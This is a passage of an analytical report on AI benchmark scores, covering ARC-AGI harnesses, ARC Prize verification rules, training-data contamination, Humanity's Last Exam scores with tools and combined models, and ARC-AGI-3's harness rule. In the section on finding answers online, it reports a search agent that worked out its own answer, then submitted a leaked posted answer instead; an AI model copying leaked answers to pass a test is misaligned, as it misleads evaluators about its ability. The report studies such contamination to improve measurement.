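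On that view, Google's Deep Think does inside a product much of what Poetiq's harness does in separate code. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Users can read Poetiq's code and count its calls to the model, but Google provides Deep Think as a finished product, so they have to infer the amount of search from the tokens, the time and the bill.

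TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) compares Poetiq and Deep Think on semi-private puzzles. Poetiq scored 54% at $30.57 a puzzle, and Deep Think scored 45% at $77.16. This is the closest comparison to an equal-budget test, since both systems used Gemini 3 models, and the outside harness scored higher at less than half the cost. Poetiq could run Python to check its guesses exactly against the examples. ARC Prize tests commercial models without a code interpreter, so Deep Think had to check its guesses by reasoning.

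Poetiq lost this advantage within days, when GPT-5.2 Pro matched its score at half the price. The ordinary version of GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at its highest effort for $1.90 a puzzle. The Pro version cost eight times as much and scored 1.3 points higher, a difference of one or two puzzles. Two months later, Google's new Deep Think beat Poetiq's December score by 30 points for less than half of Poetiq's price.

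Chollet and colleagues had predicted that general improvements from harnesses would move "behind the API", the interface through which customers use a model. The falling prices fit that prediction, but they do not show that providers copied anyone's refinement loop, because better training could also have lowered prices. Chollet and colleagues also expected the most accurate systems for particular tasks to keep using outside verifiers, and Imbue's seven-point gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro supports that prediction.

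### ARC Prize's rules for outside systems

By late 2025, companies were using ARC scores to launch products and raise money, but self-reported scores came from different puzzles and prompts. ARC Prize (2025) announced the ARC Prize Verified programme on 4 November. It recognises only scores that ARC Prize has measured on hidden puzzles, and a panel of academics reviews its methods. ARC Prize then added a leaderboard category called "Model Refinements", which lists systems like Poetiq's separately from models tested alone.

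The current rules, in ARC Prize's testing policy, allow a submitted system to use the internet and call commercial models. It must run from start to finish within 12 hours without manual help, and ARC Prize staff inspect the code first. The whole solution has to be open source, so publishing a model's weights is not enough. (ARC-AGI-3 has separate rules for harnesses.)

The $10,000 limit on a run, which o3-preview's larger run far exceeded, also applies here. That allows about $83 for each of the 120 puzzles. In 2025, Gemini 3 Deep Think came close to the limit at about $9,300, while Poetiq's run cost about $3,700. ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run, not an average of several.

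A system's public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 must also be within three percentage points of each other. A developer can tune a harness to the public puzzles, and a much lower score on the hidden ones would reveal it. But three points is only three or four puzzles. If every puzzle were an independent coin toss, a system that wasn't tuned this way would still exceed the limit about two times in three. Real gaps should be smaller, because ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty and a system reliably solves some puzzles and fails others. Even so, Land's verified system scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one, a gap of 3.2 points, which is slightly over the current limit. Under the policy, older verified entries may not meet every present rule.

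The three-point rule applies to submitted systems, but commercial models can show larger gaps between public and semi-private scores. Imbue measured 88.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the public puzzles, while Google reported 77.1%, apparently on the semi-private ones. If those figures are comparable, the gap for the model alone is 11 points, eight over the limit.

For commercial models, ARC Prize turns tools off by default, including code execution, and states any exception in the published settings. It rules out web search because a query could leak a hidden puzzle. Providers must retain no data. They must also earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a model with so many paying customers cannot be specialised for one benchmark. These precautions can change the system being tested. Land reports that the no-retention mode disabled his models' tool calls during the semi-private run.

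### ARC puzzles in the training data

Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code unprompted, which is the evidence that Gemini's training included ARC puzzles. ARC Prize sends puzzles to a model as arrays of digits, but while solving one, Deep Think wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours were right. Even someone who knew ARC's ten colours but not their numbers would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

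The trace does not show that Google trained on the semi-private puzzles or that the exposure was deliberate. In its analysis of the year's results, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we cannot tell" whether the exposure was deliberate, and that the size of the effect was also unknown.

The hidden puzzles offer limited protection because people designed them in the same style as the public ones. Chollet and colleagues call the benefit of training on similar puzzles a new form of overfitting, which ordinarily means learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones. They still credit reasoning models with some ability to adapt. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that larger models' higher scores could reflect better reasoning, contamination or training aimed at the benchmark, and that the available results cannot separate these causes. In the contest for small systems with fixed hardware,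 the winning entry reached 24% after training on many synthetic puzzles.

This complicates the distinction between a model and a harness, because both can supply knowledge of the benchmark. ARC Prize tests commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 without an outside harness, but it does not limit how companies prepare them, as Pfister and Jud noted of its contests. Suppose one company spends $1 million training a model on puzzles like ARC's, while another writes a loop that checks programs against the examples. ARC Prize would list the first result as that of a model alone and leave the $1 million out of the reported cost. It would list the second in a separate category and include the cost of running the loop on each puzzle.

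There are practical reasons to treat training and harnesses differently. ARC Prize can switch off a tool but cannot remove a training set from a finished model, and the ability that training produces is at least part of the product customers buy. The leaderboard still rewards preparation that outsiders cannot inspect, while a harness's preparation is visible to anyone who reads its code. A bare score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore measures what a model can do without outside help during the test, not how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

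### A record without a model

The press presented Poetiq's result as a victory over Google. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3* did explain that Poetiq had built its system on Gemini 3 Pro, and described the system as a controller that criticises and improves the output of whichever model it uses. Poetiq had neither trained nor modified Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 31% of the puzzles without Poetiq's loop.

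Poetiq's claim to the December record was nevertheless sound. ARC Prize ran the published system on hidden puzzles, where it beat Google's best product at a lower price. Poetiq also reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle, which suggests that the method did not depend on Gemini. Buyers of AI systems have no reason to care whether the company that wrote the harness also trained the model. Accepting Deep Think's record but not Poetiq's would be hard to justify, because Deep Think also gets its advantage from additional search around a Gemini model.

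Poetiq said in January 2026, when it announced that it had raised $45.8 million, that its technology could improve "any AI use case". The ARC result cannot establish this broader claim, because most tasks do not come with examples that a program can use to check an answer. Critics objected that the solver was specific to ARC, and Chollet and colleagues described every refinement harness they had seen as specific to one domain.

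Poetiq's next record also had weaker evidence. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that the company reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle, after changing its prompt and code. That score came from the public puzzles, so comparing it with GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% on the semi-private ones would mix the effect of the harness with the difference between the sets.

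A small company may have no way to settle such doubts. Imbue submitted its system for semi-private testing in early 2026 and learned that ARC Prize had paused new community submissions, so Imbue's 95.1% remains a public-set score. ARC Prize now verifies only exceptional entries chosen by its board, partly to limit how often the hidden puzzles leave its control.

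## Web search, tools and several models: Humanity's Last Exam

ARC Prize normally tests commercial models without web search or code, but companies often advertise scores achieved with both on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in a version that ran several agents in parallel. Five months later, the video-conferencing company Zoom claimed the record with 48.1%, using large models from OpenAI and Google.

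### The exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in over a hundred subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). About 14% of the questions include an image. Roughly a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer. A language model compares each response with the official answer.

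Contributors first had to try every question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected those that the models could answer. About 13,000 questions passed, and expert reviewers chose from them. The low initial scores, including 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, were therefore partly a result of the exam's design. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

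"Humanity's Last Exam" also explained in advance what a high score would mean. It said models might exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". A high score would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently, because the exam consists of structured problems with known answers.

### Four scores for Grok 4

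| System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no tools | All | 25.4% |
| Grok 4, with tools | All | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with tools | All | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with tools | Text only | 50.7% |

Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives the first three scores. The tools were a Python interpreter and internet access. The fourth score comes from xAI's launch page, *Grok 4* (2025), which introduces Heavy as "the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam". That score was on the text-only questions, which the page mentions only further down.

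Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* counts 2,158 text-only questions and keeps that set separate from the full exam because people often confuse their scores. If both of Heavy's scores came from the same run, it got about 1,094 text questions right and about 1,110 questions right overall, which leaves only about 16 correct answers among the 342 questions with images.

xAI called Grok 4 the most intelligent model in the world, though it did not call it AGI on the launch page. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) repeated the boast in its headline and reported that xAI was claiming the top score on the exam. The figure that travelled was often 44.4%, without a clear account of what had produced it. TechRadar's *xAI debuts powerful Grok 4 AI model* put it beside the 25.4% that Grok 4 scored without tools, which makes the parallel agents look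 responsible for the whole 19-point difference. Tools had added 13 of those points and the agents about six. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a newsletter article, mislabelled 44.4% as a score without tools.

The same article reports that, without tools, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 21%, which put Grok 4 about four points ahead. With tools, they reached 26.9% and 24.9%, and Grok 4's lead grew to 12 points. xAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train Grok 4 to write its own search queries and run code. Some of the skill behind the higher score was therefore in the model's weights. Grok 4 may also have sometimes found the exam's answers online. Zoom's leaderboard marks systems whose makers mention filtering out pages that contain the answers, and Grok 4 has no mark.

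### Stored knowledge and looked-up knowledge

One of the exam's published sample questions asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model without tools must recall the answer from training or infer it from other facts about bird anatomy. A model with web search can look for a paper on the subject and check that it describes the right bone, so much of the difficulty lies in finding and judging a source.

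Another sample question asks on which kinds of graph (a network of points and lines) a certain random process settles into a uniform distribution. Search helps less here, but a code interpreter might help more, since the model could simulate some small cases. A single score with tools reflects a mix of remembered facts, research skill and calculation that varies by subject. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% on the exam at its launch in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the largest gains were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics.

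Testing a model with tools is legitimate, since people use libraries and computers too. But the exam's organisers required questions that a simple search could not answer, and they checked this before there were thousands of web pages about the exam. An agent may now find a page that contains both a question and its official answer.

### Finding the answers online

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) measured how often search agents find copies of the exam online. They gave the exam to three agents from Perplexity and logged every page the agents retrieved. Each agent retrieved a copy of the exam from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data sets, for about 3.4% of the questions. The exam's organisers had restricted access to their own copy there, but other users had posted unrestricted ones. In one case, an agent worked out an answer,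 saw that it differed from the posted answer and submitted the posted one instead.

The agents were more accurate on the flagged questions, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran the agents on them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Since only 3.4% of the exam is affected, the overall score would fall by at most about half a point. The share of affected questions may differ for other agents, since those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

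Answers can also leak from other sites. In a further test, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before the exam came out. Scores fell, most clearly for Perplexity's strongest agent, but stayed well above the scores without search, so copying from pages about the exam cannot explain the whole benefit of searching. It is hard to determine how much copying contributed, because some newer pages contain legitimate information and the date filter missed pages with no recorded date.

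In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check retrieved pages from any site for leaked answers. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on 149 of the exam's questions, mostly in biology and medicine. The agent found explicit answers to three questions and got all three right. Search raised its total from 23 correct answers to 37, so the detected leaks explain at most three of the 14 additional correct answers.

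Wang and colleagues nonetheless estimate the inflation on these questions at up to 4%, about twice what three leaked answers out of 149 could produce. They appear to have compared the agent's overall score with its score on questions where the search returned no benchmark-related pages. Their own analysis found that benchmark-related pages do not reliably help unless they contain the answer. However, their detector missed some leaks in a separate check, so there may have been more than three.

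Web searches turn up answers to older tests far more often. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found explicit answers for about a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam. It could already answer nearly all of them, so its score rose only from 97% to 99%. More answers to Humanity's Last Exam may appear online as it gets older, and a leaked answer is more likely to change the result on a hard question.

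Blocking Hugging Face alone is not enough, so Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filters, checks of the agents' logs and disclosure of both. Anthropic used a strict version of this approach for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to a summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the model tried to open them. Another Claude model then reviewed every transcript, and Anthropic marked wrong any answer it confirmed the model had retrieved from such a page. This may slightly understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those questions unaided.

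Han and colleagues also doubt that the exam is a suitable test for search agents. It gives no credit for searching well, and its questions do not depend on recent information. They recommend benchmarks built around finding information and caution against judging online models with a test designed for offline ones.

### Zoom's 48.1%

On 10 December 2025, Zoom's chief technology officer, Xuedong Huang, announced a score of 48.1% on the full exam, compared with 45.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with tools. The difference is about 58 questions, and each score has a standard error of about one point.

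Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam*, describes a system in which several models proposed answers, then challenged and refined one another's reasoning. A verification stage used all of this material to determine the final answer. Zoom's own software, the "Z-scorer", selected or refined the models' outputs. The system could therefore choose an answer that only one model had proposed, which a majority vote would usually reject. Huang did not explain how the Z-scorer judged answers, how many candidates it considered or what the run cost.

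He did write that Zoom's approach combined its own small models with those of other companies. But his follow-up post, *Zoom AI* (2025), labels the 48.1% system "GPT-5 + Gemini 3 Pro Preview", so it is unclear whether Zoom's models contributed to the score. Zoom's customers were not using this system. The post says the results came from a research setting and that Zoom was still working on the system's speed.

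Griffin (2026) collected the reactions in *Zoom AI smashes the world's best AI models*. Max Rumpf, an AI engineer, wrote that Zoom had "strung together API calls to Gemini, GPT, Claude et al." and then claimed the record. He thought that using several models was smart and that most applications should do it, but he objected to Zoom taking credit for other people's work, because its announcement on social media obscured that it had not trained the model. Ryan Pream, who runs an AI company, dismissed the result as a harness around somebody else's model and "just noise".

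Hongcheng Zhu, a developer, defended Zoom by comparing the exam to data-science contests on Kaggle, where everyone knows that winning usually requires combining models. Huang's blog post was also more open than Rumpf's criticism implies. It thanked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name for making the result possible. Huang claimed to have surpassed the limits of any single model, so his claim was about a system rather than one model.

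That claim was out of date within a day, because OpenAI published a score of 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro with tools on 11 December. Zoom then replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in its system and announced 53.0% on 29 December. UC Today's *Zoom Claims AI Crown with Benchmark Victory Over OpenAI and Google* presented this as a defeat for the two companies, although their models had produced Zoom's answers.

### Different models or more computation?

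Combining models can help if they fail on different questions. The two models in Zoom's second system scored 45.5% and 45.8% alone, assuming it used the ordinary version of GPT-5.2. If their failures were independent, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.545 × 0.542, or about 70%, of the questions. Zoom's system scored well below that, at 53.0%, so either the models must often have failed on the same questions or the system must often have chosen the wrong answer.

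Zoom's second system beat its better component model by 7.2 points, while the first had beaten Gemini by only 2.3. The difference may be due to the first system's weaker model, GPT-5, which scored just 35.2% alone and so had fewer correct answers to contribute. But Zoom may also have improved its harness between the two runs.

Even the 7.2 points may owe little to using models from different companies. Several providers offer a "heavy" or "pro" version of a model, which spends more computation on each question. The scores with tools on Zoom's leaderboard show how much these versions gain:

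| Model | Questions | Ordinary version | Heavy or pro version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | All | 38.6% | 44.4% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | All | 35.2% | 42.0% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | All | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 52.1% | 58.7% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 52.2% | 57.2% | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Text only | 44.9% | 51.0% | 6.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Text only | 32.9% | 38.3% | 5.4 |

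All seven gains are between 4.5 and 6.8 points, only slightly less than Zoom's. Extra computation could therefore account for most of Zoom's gain. Neither of Huang's posts reports a run of the workflow with a single model on the same budget, which would be needed to separate the effect of extra computation from that of using several models.

Combining models looks more valuable on DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark in which agents research a topic and compile a complete list of answers, than on Humanity's Last Exam. Huang reported 76.3% on DeepSearchQA for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro together, compared with 59.4% and 56.6% separately. Two agents can merge their lists, so each can supply items that the other missed, whereas on an exam question with one answer, the system has to choose between the models' answers.

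Outside systems held the exam record only briefly. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Zoom's score by a tenth of a point on 5 February 2026. Five days later, Poetiq, the company behind the ARC-AGI-2 refinement loop, took the lead with 55.0%, and GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it in March. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools, higher than either Zoom or Poetiq had scored with them.

A score can also come from two models because one answers the questions that the other refuses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. If Opus 4.8 got half of them right, it contributed between four and five percentage points. In August 2026, the pair ranked first on the exam in results from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 55.5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* found that Fable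 5's standing on benchmarks dropped considerably when testers counted its refusals as failures. Readers who saw only the name Fable 5 would not have known that Opus 4.8 had answered some of the questions.

### Has the gap between tools and no tools narrowed?

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21% | 24.9% | 3.9 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 | 7% |
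| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

Tools added fewer points to Mythos Preview in April 2026 than to Grok 4 in July 2025, but more than to o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mythos Preview also had less room to improve, because it failed fewer questions without tools. For both Grok 4 and Mythos Preview, tools corrected about 18% of the answers that the model got wrong without them. By that measure, tools helped Mythos Preview as much as Grok 4, and may have helped it more, since Anthropic blocked leaked answers and xAI mentioned no such precaution. The tool budgets may also have differed. Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens per question, with compaction every 50,000.

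Mythos Preview still had the highest score with tools when Zoom last updated its leaderboard, on 23 July 2026, followed by Fable 5 at 64.5%. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, later reported a higher score for Claude Opus 5 with web search. The model answered 65 of 84 questions correctly, or 77%, at $0.46 per question. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 85%. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 54.9% on the exam, but the 22-point difference would measure the benefit of search only if OpenRouter's 84 questions were as hard as the rest.

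GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models came out after Zoom's last update. Artificial Analysis' methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the full exam among its legacy tests. The company's main index uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, and allows no tools. Its scores for newer models therefore cannot show whether the gap has changed since Zoom's update.

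## ARC-AGI-3's rule against harnesses, March to August 2026

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 with a rule that excluded the kinds of tools and assembled systems companies had used on Humanity's Last Exam. Every model received the same short prompt and had to play unfamiliar games without outside help. The best model scored 0.5%. By the end of July, commercial models using developers' harnesses had scored 99% to 100% on the 25 public games, but not on the hidden games that ARC Prize used.

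### Games without instructions

The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win.

In the public game ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Some markers rotate the symbol and others change its colour. The player also has limited energy and can use each refuelling station only once. A newcomer has to discover all of this by moving around and watching what happens.

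Every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that random play occasionally completes, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would give no advantage.

### Counting moves, not computation

A player's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, the level score is

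S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* illustrates. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The equation in the technical report caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the report's text puts the maximum at 115%. *Memento 3* (2026), a paper about another agent for these games, also squares first.)

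A game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the player finished, so early levels alone add little to the score. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 finished level 1 of ka59, a seven-level game, in 37 actions and then got stuck. It scored 2.04% for the game, which implies a human baseline of 28 actions, because (28/37)² is 57% and level 1 carries only 1/28 of the weight.

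Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so a harness can run any amount of computation between moves without losing points. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this gives agents an incentive to run scripts on the record of earlier moves rather than press a button to see what it does, because only the button press lowers the score. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, reports that an agent could work on a difficult game for up to about 48 hours. ARC Prize's human players had about 20 minutes.

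### Who sets the human baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants had one attempt per game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

That rule is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, the statement describes the group rather than each person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. With ten players, a game that only one person in ten can finish has about a one in four chance of meeting the rule.

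ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level using only the people who finished it. It ranks them by number of actions and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two. If four people finish, the baseline is the third-lowest count. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful player.

ARC Prize originally used the second-fastest player as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 100%. It changed both rules in April 2026. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best route, so a single lucky run could set an unfair baseline. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline on all but one level still lost points overall.

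*momom2's shortform* called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to produce the result. The objection has some force, because most attempts by people did not finish the game and squaring makes moderate inefficiency look severe. An AI that finished every level in three times the human number of actions would score only 11%. But people who failed usually got much further than the models did. On bp35, eight of the ten best players failed to finish but completed six to eight of its nine levels. A gentler formula would have raised the models' scores only slightly, because the models rarely got past the first level or two.

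### One prompt for every model

The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the rest of the prompt, ARC Prize asks the model for an action and explains that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes. ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, but software still has to send the grids to the model and pass its actions back to the game. ARC Prize now calls this setup its Standard harness.

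One of the two reasons for the rule was that a developer who has seen the public games can build the solutions to those games into a harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a program that only replays human moves. According to the technical report, the program scores 100% on the public games, though the community leaderboard lists it at 95.3%.

Second, even a developer who has never seen a particular game can give a model advice about games of this type. ARC Prize did not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" such a system. Its human players had no briefing or outside tools, and it thought a generally intelligent machine should manage under the same conditions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Chollet defended the rule similarly, arguing that a general intelligence should be able to face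 any new task without specially written instructions.

The rule does not exclude all outside help. ARC Prize acknowledged that a model might use its provider's own tools behind the interface, where nobody else could see them. The comparison with people is also imperfect, since a person remembers the previous move without writing it down. In July, OpenAI objected to how the official setup handled its model's reasoning, and ARC Prize later added a second official condition.

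The first published scores differ from those in the April version of the technical report:

| Model | Launch coverage | April report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

ARC Prize had changed the scoring rules in between, but those changes could only raise a score, so they do not explain GPT-5.4's fall. The ranking of the four models means little when scores are this low. Newer models did no better at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% in May.

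### The Duke harness and two games

ARC Prize supported the rule with an experiment. It had commissioned researchers, including a team at Duke University, to build general harnesses using only the public games ls20, ft09 and vc33. The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search and process its record of earlier moves, because a long series of 64-by-64 grids soon fills a context window. The harness solved all three games in about as many actions as people need.

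ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the models could perceive the grids and use the interface, but that a harness's success on games its designers have seen "does not translate to unseen environments".

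The tr87 result supports the first conclusion, since record-keeping could not have taken Opus 4.6 to 97.1% if the model had been unable to read the grids. The two games do not support the second conclusion, because the Duke team had seen neither of them. The harness succeeded on tr87, which was not one of the three development games, although The Decoder described it as a "known environment".

Difficulty is a simpler explanation for the contrast. Half of the 12 people who tried tr87 finished it, compared with one in seven for bp35. Rodionov found the same pattern with a different harness, developed mostly on ls20. With it, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 100% on tr87 and under 5% on bp35.

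The Duke team's overall result also suggests that its approach transferred. The community leaderboard lists an agent by the same researchers, dated 13 March, that searched its game logs and ran Python on them. It scored 50.2% across the 25 public games. Even if it scored 100% on the three development games, it averaged at least 43% on the other 22. The score is self-reported, and the team may have seen more games by then, so this is not a clean test. It is still better evidence than the two games that suggest the approach did not transfer, because those were chosen for their contrast.

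The replay program is stronger support for ARC Prize's rule because it shows that a perfect public score requires no intelligence. This holds whether or not the harnesses people built depended on prior knowledge.

### From 50% to 100% in four months

ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for harnesses. Systems must be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize does not normally check the scores, and it warned against treating them as evidence of progress towards AGI. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion of an early harness by the company Symbolica, one reader objected that "The challenge isn't about harness development", while another thought it worth finding out how an agent would do with a simple, efficient interface to the games.

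These are some of the entries that ARC Prize lists, all on the public games:

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Duke team's log-searching agent | 50.2% | not given |
| 4 May | DreamTeam | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| 15 May | OpenClaw, adapted by ARC Prize | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| 1 July | OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| 7 July | Polyphony Agent | 19.8% | $115 |
| 9 July | NOOA, from Nvidia | 85.1% | $332 |
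| 15 July | baseline1, by Rodionov | 99.0% | $400 |
| 19 July | Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| 29 July | Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |

A harness did not guarantee success. OpenClaw had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2%. Polyphony built and checked a set of rules for each game, much as the best systems did, but reached only 19.8%.

Some of the rise must have come from better models. Rodionov's agent scored 41.3% with GPT-5.4 and 58.1% with GPT-5.5 in the spring, using the same prompts. Models also improved without outside harnesses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% under the official rule on 24 July, about 60 times the best score at the benchmark's launch.

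### Writing the rules as a program

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines failed runs and helps explain what the successful harnesses added. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by its fourth move that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two observations into a plan for copying the target picture. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding how it worked, then carried the misunderstanding into later levels.

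Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that makes the model state its theory of a game as a computer program. It works in a cycle:

1. The model writes a program with two parts. One turns the coloured cells into objects, such as a key or a wall. The other gives the effect of each action on those objects.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and compares the predicted results with the recorded ones. The program passes only if there are no mismatches. Otherwise the model sees where the prediction failed and revises the program.
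3. The model chooses a target, which may be the end of the level or a position where it can test an uncertain rule. The harness then searches for a sequence of moves that reaches the target inside the program, without touching the real game.
4. The harness plays the sequence in the real game, one move at a time. If a result differs from the prediction, it abandons the remaining moves and returns control to the model.

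On level 3 of ls20, for example, the program might predict that the key will stay orange as it crosses a certain cell, but in the real game the key turns blue. The harness then stops, and the model has to add a rule for colour-changing markers that also fits all earlier observations.

This is a refinement loop, but it checks programs against recorded moves instead of the example pairs that Greenblatt and Poetiq used. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle comes with its examples, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to create them, using an action for each. A wrong program can pass the check here too, because the record only covers situations that have already come up. Rodionov suspected that agents often failed because they committed early to a mistaken program and then refined it instead of considering alternatives.

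With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games and finished all 183 levels in 57% of the human baseline's total actions. Much of that efficiency comes from planning inside the program, where the model can try thousands of routes and only the one it plays counts toward its actions.

Other harnesses reached similar scores without a complete program of the game. NVIDIA used AVO, an agent it had built to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps a persistent memory, and a supervisor redirects the agent when it stops making progress. With Opus 5, it finished every public level in 6,624 actions and scored 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler loop, also with Opus 5. The harness writes every board to a log file. The model searches that file, runs scripts on it, and writes its next moves to another file. It created 734 scripts over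 the 25 games.

AVO and Strands weaken the argument that a high score requires a harness built for ARC. Both began as general tools for other work, but both were adapted for the games. NVIDIA took parts of AVO's game interface from VISTA, a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3, and Strands used the loop from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later system by the Duke team.

### Reruns, replays and leaks

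A score of 100% on the community leaderboard can come from quite different procedures. Schema's developers first announced their result in July, and the Hacker News commenter westurner quoted their claim of 99% "using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5". The two models played separately. Opus 4.8 played every game first, and Fable 5 replayed those on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80%. The developers kept the higher score for each game, which could raise the overall score but not lower it. Zeng and colleagues' paper reports the models separately, at 86.1% for Opus 4.8 and 99.2% for Fable 5. A single model could therefore reach 99%, but readers could not tell from the July figure how much it depended on replacing Opus 4.8's low scores.

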